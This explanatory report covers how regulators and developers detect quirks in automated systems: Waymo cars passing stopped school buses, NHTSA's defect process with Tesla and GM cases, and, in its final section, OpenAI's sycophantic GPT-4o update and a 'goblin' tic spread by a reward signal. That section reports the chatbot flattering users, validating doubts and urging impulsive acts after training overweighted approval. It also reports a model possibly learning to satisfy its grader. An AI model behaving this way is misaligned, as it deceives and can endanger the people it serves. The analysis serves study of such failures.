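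All of these cases look the same to a parent at the bus stop, and it makes sense to count them together at first because the total shows that there is a problem. But a developer who finds a convincing explanation for some of the cases may wrongly assume that it covers the rest. Waymo's explanation fits the violations of early autumn 2025 well, but it can't account for one in May and doesn't fit what the NTSB has described of the January 12 case.

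### What Waymo's monitoring and the bus cameras each caught

Waymo's field monitoring found an event that led to no citation. In October the company could see that the rate of such events was rising, and its engineers traced the increase to one change in one release. Nobody outside Waymo could have traced the cause, because it lay in what the software had predicted about the bus. Waymo can also search its cars' records in every city, including places where the buses have no cameras.

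The bus cameras have a different strength because they don't depend on how the car's software interprets events. The NTSB explains that stop-arm cameras capture vehicles that fail to stop, or to remain stopped, while the arm is out. If Waymo searched its logs for cars that passed a bus with active signals, it might miss cases where the software failed to recognize the signals. It could also miss the January 12 case, where the agent replied that the signals were inactive. A bus camera would record the violation in either case.

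Cameras also don't depend on a witness to complain. If a bus has working cameras and staff review the footage, the reporting probability r is probably close to 1. Each recording also has a time and place, so the Austin district could tell Waymo, within about two weeks of the company's assurance, that there had been five more violations. If parents had instead written that they had seen several Waymos pass buses that autumn, Waymo could far more easily have replied that a fix was on its way.

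But the cameras can record incidents only in districts that have them. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, which is reassuring only if its buses had cameras. And the district's list, like the San Francisco firefighters' reports, left out the cars that behaved properly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

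### Are the cars worse than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped buses. In a January statement quoted by Blad, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that their performance was "superior to human drivers".

This may well be true. An association of state pupil-transportation directors estimates from surveys that human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in one school year, and officials say human drivers committed the vast majority. Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street was a Waymo.

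But human drivers also vastly outnumber robotaxis, so the totals don't show which is more likely to pass a stopped bus. A fair comparison needs the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which each kind of driver fails to stop. Peña's statement doesn't include those shares. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 a week, Austin's 1.5 violations a week are fewer than 1 per 1,000 encounters nationally. That rate may be too low, because Austin accounts for only some of those encounters, and "encounters" may include buses that were moving or had their signals off.

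The district asked Waymo to guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and until then to keep them off the road when students were using buses. It repeated that request in January, after the recall. In the district's view, the existence of thousands of bad human drivers does not justify an additional hazard that one company could remove by pausing its service for a few hours a day.

Tickets also affect a fleet differently from human drivers. In Westchester County, New York, fewer than 5% of school bus citations involve repeat offenders, according to School Bus Fleet. Many of those drivers may not meet another bus for a while, but some must have learned from the fine. A ticket to one Waymo doesn't change how the others drive, so a fleet with a quirk will keep offending until the company changes the driving policy. But a good update corrects thousands of cars in under two weeks, which no city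 can do with its human drivers.

Waymo can be right about its average safety record and still have a defect to fix. Peña said much the same when announcing the recall. According to Axios, he said a strong safety record did not excuse the company from "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026)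 reports that this is nearly three quarters of the company's cars.

In its filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of those it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when every affected car had the fix. Both quotations are from Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total and the number Waymo supplied confidential.

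The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The August release had been on most cars for only about two months when Waymo replaced it, and almost a year passed between the end of the replacement's rollout and the recall query. A lower weekly rate over a longer period, in a growing fleet, could still produce more incidents. Austin's figures suggest some improvement. The district counted 19 cases by November 20 and four more by late January, so the rate fell from about three every two weeks to about one. School holidays account for part of that drop.

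Most of the cases Austin's school district had made public by January happened before the fix was complete, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened afterward. NHTSA must therefore know of many later incidents that are not in Austin's January count. Waymo's records are a likely source, because NHTSA had demanded them. NHTSA had also defined the behavior broadly enough to include passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm, so some of these incidents might never have led to a ticket.

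Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This can be true despite the later incidents, which may have happened mostly between November and March, or may have continued without leading to citations. The first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. A citation requires a camera or a witness, a district that passes the evidence on and a police department that acts on it. The period since March also includes the summer break, when few school buses run.

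## How does the US road safety regulator turn complaints into investigations?

NHTSA designed its defect system mainly for people who own their cars. An owner whose car brakes for no apparent reason can submit a complaint form called the Vehicle Owner's Questionnaire. Staff in the Office of Defects Investigation look for patterns in these complaints, and a pattern can lead to an investigation and then a recall. Robotaxis have no private owners, so the office has had to learn about them in other ways.

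### From a complaint to a recall

The owner identifies the vehicle and describes what happened. Screeners read the description, look for similar complaints and pass the more worrying complaints to specialists. NHTSA receives tens of thousands of complaints a year. Most never lead to an investigation, but they stay in a public database.

When a pattern looks serious enough, the office opens a preliminary evaluation. Investigators ask the manufacturer for its own complaints, crash records, test results and design changes, and try to work out how many vehicles have the problem and how dangerous it is. They then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a deeper study that may include their own vehicle tests. An upgrade can give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, according to TTNews. Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves, often before an investigation ends. If one refuses,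 NHTSA can order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. NHTSA can also check afterward whether a remedy worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that it is now doing this with Waymo's school bus update.

Anyone can also petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. Investigators may leave a complaint unread for years, but NHTSA must answer a petition. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny it, and if it grants the petition, it opens a formal investigation (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). In September 2026, NHTSA received the petition that Lambert describes, with three social media videos as evidence.

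### How NHTSA weighs severity against frequency

No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. NHTSA considers how often a problem occurs and how much harm it could do, so a few deaths can matter more than thousands of minor problems. The courts take a similar approach. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect involves a "significant number" of failures, and that what counts as significant depends partly on how important the part is to safety.

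Two Tesla investigations show how far severity can outweigh frequency. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility. It had found four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes and no owner complaints, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Three months later it closed another case, about unexpected braking, that involved more than 25,000 incidents but no crashes.

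### Early warning data and crash reports

Besides complaints, NHTSA receives information from manufacturers through an early warning system, which Congress created in 2000 after a series of deadly tire failures. Every quarter, larger manufacturers report claims of death and injury, along with counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims, and field reports from dealers and company staff. The counts can show a sudden rise in brake problems, but a category such as "brakes" doesn't distinguish brakes that failed from brakes that came on for no reason. To find out which happened, an investigator has to ask for the underlying records.

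The other stream is crash reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 for automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

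These reports can start an investigation quickly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency opened its evaluation on January 28 as well, based on this one incident with minor injuries.

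But the order covers only crashes, and many quirks don't cause one. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a mandatory report. The public also sees less of the crash reports than NHTSA does, because companies can have details withheld. Hill and Parkinson (2026) discuss this problem in the redacted records of fatal Tesla crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show*.

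### Tesla's unexpected braking

One recent case built on owner complaints concerns "phantom braking", in which a Tesla slows sharply for no visible reason while its driver-assistance system controls the speed. By February 16, 2022, NHTSA had received 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 416,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). In a letter to Tesla on May 4, NHTSA (2022) reported that the number of complaints had reached 758.

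NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, after more than four years, without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the investigation covered 695,000 vehicles and the agency had 1,182 complaints. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 incidents in total. Fewer than 5% of these had led to a complaint to NHTSA, and the true reporting rate must have been even lower, since some drivers presumably told nobody.

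The complaints described the behavior in useful detail. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it in the lane, and many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Such details can help engineers choose which conditions to test. Tesla's data showed that some of the behavior coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, a connection no owner could have established from one car.

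The number of complaints was a poor guide to how often unwanted braking occurred. NHTSA found that complaints rose around public events such as a related recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. They more than doubled in the eleven weeks after the investigation opened, even though Tesla released software updates in February and March that were meant to reduce the braking. Some of the new complaints may have described older incidents. A developer who looked only at the total might have concluded that the updates had made the braking worse.

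Reports later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the cars had stayed in their lanes, the slowing had not caused a collision and the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect. The complaints had therefore identified a real behavior, which Tesla had tried to fix, but NHTSA did not consider it dangerous enough for a recall.

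### Tesla's Full Self-Driving and red lights

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must supervise it. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists evidence from three sources separately. By December 3, the count from each source had grown, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

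| Source | Reports on October 7 | Crashes among them | Reports on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | 44 | 3 | 62 |
| Media reports | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Crash reports under the Standing General Order | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Most of the complaints described violations that ended without a crash, often because a driver could still intervene or no other car was in the way. In six of the crash reports, though, a Tesla ran a red light and hit another vehicle, and four of those crashes injured people. The initial media reports, which NHTSA lists in an attachment, came from reviews and test drives in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. Reviewers watching the system closely may notice errors that ordinary drivers correct and forget.

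The strongest evidence of a repeatable quirk was that several of the red-light incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which NHTSA learned by working with the state's transportation authority and state police. Different cars making the same mistake at one set of lights suggests that something about the place triggers it. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but if the trigger is an unusual signal layout, cars could still fail at similar intersections elsewhere.

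Finding more incidents proved slow even for Tesla. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla told the agency in January 2026 that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned mostly unrelated records. Staff still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla then expected to analyze only ten confirmed incidents a week. In March, in a later memo with the same title, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 17 to supply the last crash details. The case was still a preliminary evaluation at that point.

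### The GM complaints nobody connected

The regulator had relevant complaints about GM's faulty ignition switch but did not connect them. In some Chevrolet Cobalts and other small GM cars, a heavy key ring or a bump could turn the switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, cut the power steering, and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began the recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

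NHTSA had received thousands of complaints about the affected models over the preceding decade. Some owners reported stalls, and others reported air bags that had failed to inflate. The two problems looked unrelated to anyone who didn't know that the ignition switch controlled power to both the engine and the air bags. In 2007 staff proposed an investigation of the air bags, but a panel decided against it. The office considered the problem again in 2010 and again took no action.

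In a June 2015 audit of these failures, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that investigators had not understood how the position of the switch affected the air bags. They had also overlooked a Wisconsin state trooper's report, which GM had submitted, that identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash. More broadly, the inspector general found that a single employee did the first screening of all complaints, roughly 330 a day, and set aside about nine in ten. Screeners lacked training, and the office did little to verify the early warning data that manufacturers supplied.

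GM made the pattern harder to see by quietly changing the switch during production and keeping the same part number. Investigators comparing older and newer cars would have seen fewer failures in the newer ones but no recorded design change to explain the drop. A fleet developer creates the same problem if it changes a policy without recording the change, or doesn't tell outside investigators which version each car was running.

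In 2016 the inspector general reported that NHTSA had not consistently applied reforms it agreed to after a 2011 audit. In 2023 the inspector general found that the agency had reorganized its defects office and modernized its data systems, but had not fully established its process for ranking risks and was missing its own deadlines for investigations.

### When one company owns every car

Waymo owns all of its robotaxis, so there are no private owners to complain to NHTSA when a car starts behaving oddly or to make warranty claims, and no dealers to write field reports about customers' problems. Riders who complain will probably complain to Waymo, and bystanders are unlikely to know that NHTSA accepts complaints. The evidence NHTSA listed when it opened five recent cases shows this difference from privately owned cars.

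| Case and opening date | Complaints to NHTSA | Other reports listed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, unexpected braking, February 2022 | 354 | None | 0 |
| Tesla, Full Self-Driving violations, October 2025 | 44 | 14 | 14 |
| Waymo, stopped school buses, October 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Waymo, child struck near a school, January 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tesla robotaxis, school-zone speeding, October 2026 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

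The last case is the petition Lambert describes. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) treats it as still under review. All three robotaxi cases began with four reports or fewer. For the school bus evaluation, NHTSA had only the television report.

Opening cases on so little evidence is sensible when all the cars share a policy, but it leaves the regulator dependent on the developer for nearly everything else. NHTSA could compare Tesla's account of phantom braking with hundreds of complaints from people unconnected to the company, but for a robotaxi fleet it has to look for independent evidence from police, school districts and journalists.

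### Two questions for Waymo

On December 3, 2025, NHTSA sent its questions about Full Self-Driving to Tesla and a long list of questions about school buses to Waymo. It asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident.

Turning a count of violations into a rate requires the number of encounters, or exposure. Twenty violations would be one failure per 100 encounters if the cars had 2,000 encounters, but one per 10,000 if they had 200,000. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Full Self-Driving engaged, which is useful but doesn't show how many red lights the cars met. Even a count of bus encounters may leave out buses that Waymo's software failed to recognize.

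How Waymo learned of each incident shows how well its monitoring works. If Waymo listed 40 incidents but had learned of 10 of them only from school districts, its monitoring would have missed at least a quarter of the known cases. Its claim to be monitoring the problem would be much stronger if it had found all 40 before anyone complained.

NHTSA also asked for the software version in each incident, in enough detail to show updates, which would help separate failures before the fix from failures after it. It also asked what part remote staff played in deciding whether a car could pass a stopped bus. Less than six weeks later, a remote agent's wrong answer preceded the violation in Austin that the NTSB is investigating. A company that doesn't respond fully to such requests can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series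 of violations.

### Who noticed the chains and gates?

An earlier Waymo recall shows why it matters how a developer learns of a problem. Waymo's cars had sometimes driven into chains, gates and similar barriers, which can be thin and hard to detect. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 13, 2024, and ten days later sent Waymo a list of seven such collisions since December 2022, none of which had injured anyone.

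Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its internal safety processes had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and that software updates were in progress when NHTSA began its examination. NHTSA could still have recognized a pattern in incident reports while Waymo's engineers were working on the same problem. But Waymo doesn't say when it first identified the pattern or what prompted this, so an outsider can't tell how far ahead of NHTSA the company was.

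Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, the earliest in February 2024, before the agency sent its list. NHTSA had therefore recognized the pattern from an incomplete set of cases. On November 7, Waymo began releasing the software that it credits with greatly reducing the risk, and every car had it by December 26. The last known collision occurred on December 11, during the rollout.

The recall followed in May 2025, more than four months after the last car had received the update. It covered 1,212 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage, and Waymo sent no letters to owners because it owned every car. Waymo's Safety Board said it decided on the recall to meet reporting obligations. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall can therefore be mainly a public record of a completed repair. The record still gives regulators and other developers a description of the failure that they might not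 otherwise get.

### What complaints can and cannot establish

A good complaint can establish that a behavior occurred and describe the conditions, and several independent complaints that match in detail make a coincidence unlikely. Complaints are weaker evidence about causes, because a driver who sincerely reports that a car sped up by itself can be right about the acceleration but wrong about what caused it. In December 2026 NHTSA denied a petition about sudden acceleration that involved an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. It found no evidence that the alleged electronics flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). In 2021 the agency denied an earlier petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas and concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

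Complaints also can't establish how often a problem occurs, because the share of incidents that people report is unknown. Statistical tests can show that a model or version attracts an unusual share of complaints, but publicity can produce the same result. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, especially for robotaxis. In October 2025, NHTSA had no complaints about Waymo cars and school buses, although the cars had by then repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin.

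## How did flattery and goblins spread through ChatGPT before OpenAI acted?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two quirks that ChatGPT's models picked up because training accidentally rewarded them. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. By November, OpenAI's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers, and the company took about four months to trace this to one personality setting.

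### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The model's resulting behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

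The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides complimenting people, the sycophantic model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

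An invented example shows how this can happen although nobody asks for flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by:

0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w

The honest answer scores 0.05 higher than the flattering one when w is 0.3, but 0.05 lower when w is 0.5. Training then starts to favor flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin as before.

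OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that staff similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The three accounts agree that user feedback mattered, but they leave open how much the other changes contributed. OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update without the thumbs signal.

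### What each check showed before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
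| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |

None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival lab, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

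Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team had found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal test results left out that discussion. Even so, the warning was probably more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

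OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) wrote in *2nd May 2025* that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its experts. That criticism is fair here, but a company that held back every update some tester disliked would release very little. Deciding when testers' unease is enough to hold back an update is part of triage.

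The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this quirk because it counted, among other signs of approval, the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded the model for earning. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers had improved. The side-by-side comparisons and return visits were not much more independent, since people who enjoy praise may prefer flattering answers and come back for more.

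### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users started complaining right away. One mockingly tested ChatGPT by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday, April 29, chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

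Users were well placed to notice this quirk. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the flattery showed up in ordinary conversations, and regular users could compare the model with the one they had used days earlier. The flattery occurred so often that there would have been many complaints even if users had reported only a tiny fraction of cases.

People had much more trouble spotting a milder form of the same behavior. OpenAI had gone back to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among those Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company did not want to go back further and lose its gains in math, science and coding. In March, before the April update, Altman and other executives had received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were reports of a quirk, although the senders were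 delighted. Altman asked colleagues to look into them, but the staff who searched conversations for problems were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, not users in distress.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises were, or that flattery caused any of them. But after the rollback, many people relied heavily on the chatbot through the spring and summer, while the March version was still the default. OpenAI replaced it in August with GPT-5, which validated users less, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

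### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other tests
- give more weight to expert spot checks
- let some volunteers try certain models before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

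There is good evidence that OpenAI began measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, they may partly reflect GPT-5 learning to satisfy that grader.

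When users later found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The person who started the thread still complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before. In April, OpenAI had released a popular change without first running such a test.

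In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports results for it. But neither that document nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has a separate section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the improvement has lasted. Reddit users were still divided over it in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*.

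The promise to block launches is harder to assess. In the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test that simulates difficult conversations about self-harm: 9.9% of its messages broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3%. OpenAI launched it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

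As in April 2025, results from live use outweighed a warning from before release. But this time the live experiment counted bad responses instead of satisfied users, which is a much better reason to proceed. The pre-release test was also deliberately harder than normal use. It is still unclear whether the live experiment was large enough to detect a rise in something so rare.

OpenAI has become more open about small changes. Its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 mention a reduction in "teaser-style phrasing", a change OpenAI might once have made without comment. But they don't mention that the company retired a personality setting that month because of goblins. In June 2025, OpenAI also announced that it was withdrawing a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. That case shows that formal monitoring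 can catch a bad update quickly when it already measures the problem.

### How a few goblins became a pattern

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

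A 175% rise means the word became 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 responses would give the same percentage. The level did not seem alarming at the time. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and some users probably enjoyed it.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI then looked at ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting, which lets users choose the chatbot's style. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

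A developer can turn those two shares into a relative rate by dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

If each mention came from a different response, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention goblins. The true ratio would be lower if Nerdy responses more often mentioned goblins several times.

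This kind of concentration doesn't show up in an overall average. If 1 in 100 Nerdy responses mentioned a goblin, the rate elsewhere would be about 1 in 7,800, and the average across ChatGPT would be about 1 in 2,700. Someone who saw only the average might think goblin mentions were rare and evenly spread.

The slice also made it less likely that the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, since goblins should then have appeared more evenly across settings. But it didn't prove that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the setting's system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language, might have produced some of the goblins on its own.

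### From the Nerdy setting to the reward behind it

To test the training explanation, OpenAI examined responses that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. Comparing within a task matters because answers to a question about folklore will mention goblins whatever the reward. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

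OpenAI's account does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If higher and lower scores were equally likely in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of the 21 would show higher scores about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation. OpenAI chose this signal from several, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely, but the personality slice had already given reason to suspect it.

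The audit explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the one-third of mentions that came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although only responses with the prompt earned the reward. For example, the rate might triple from 100 to 300 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it. The habit would still look like a Nerdy quirk, even though it was also growing without the prompt.

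This kind of transfer is possible because one model produces all the personalities. Training that makes a phrase more likely under one personality's prompt changes the network they all share, so the phrase may become more likely under the other prompts too.

A related experiment shows how small the responsible part of a reward can be. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on scores from a judge, another model that grades responses. They also had a second judge score each response, and split the reward into the average of the two scores, c, and half the difference between them, s. They then trained on:

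r = c + αs

With α at 1, the reward was the original judge's score, and the model picked up a hidden trait in training. With α at 0, the model did not pick up the trait in either of the two setups tested, although it still learned the required format. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few percent of the reward's variation. OpenAI's account does not describe a comparable test, such as training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence that the reward caused the wider habit is strong but indirect.

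### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

The reward was only the start of a feedback loop that OpenAI describes:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain goblins.
3. The model produces more responses with goblins.
4. Engineers use some of the model's responses as examples for further training.
5. The model learns from those examples to mention goblins more readily.

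After the fourth step, the habit no longer depends on the original reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's training data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were justified.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out training examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The new model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

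Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a file OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wired wrote about it on April 28, 2026, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

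Like Waymo's restriction on freeway driving, the instruction kept a quirk from appearing without removing it from the policy. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction and see the goblins again. Adding a sentence to the prompt is much faster than retraining, so it was a sensible stopgap for a harmless habit. It would be less reliable against a dangerous one, because the instruction works only in products that include it and only as long as the model follows it.

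### Why one quirk took days to find and the other months

The flattery in the April update was strong and arrived within two days, so users could compare the new model with the old one. The goblins increased over several releases, and no single answer gave users much reason to complain. The complaints that led OpenAI to count the words were about overfamiliarity, and the count included goblins only because one researcher had noticed them. The milder flattery of March 2025 was more like the goblins, since there was no sudden change for users to point to.

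User ratings were a poor way to detect either quirk. User approval had helped produce the flattery, so flattering answers scored well. Goblins probably had little effect on ratings, since readers might find them charming or not notice them. To catch the flattery, OpenAI needed a measure that could go down even when users were pleased, such as a separate score for sycophancy. To catch the goblins, it needed counts of goblin mentions by release and personality setting.

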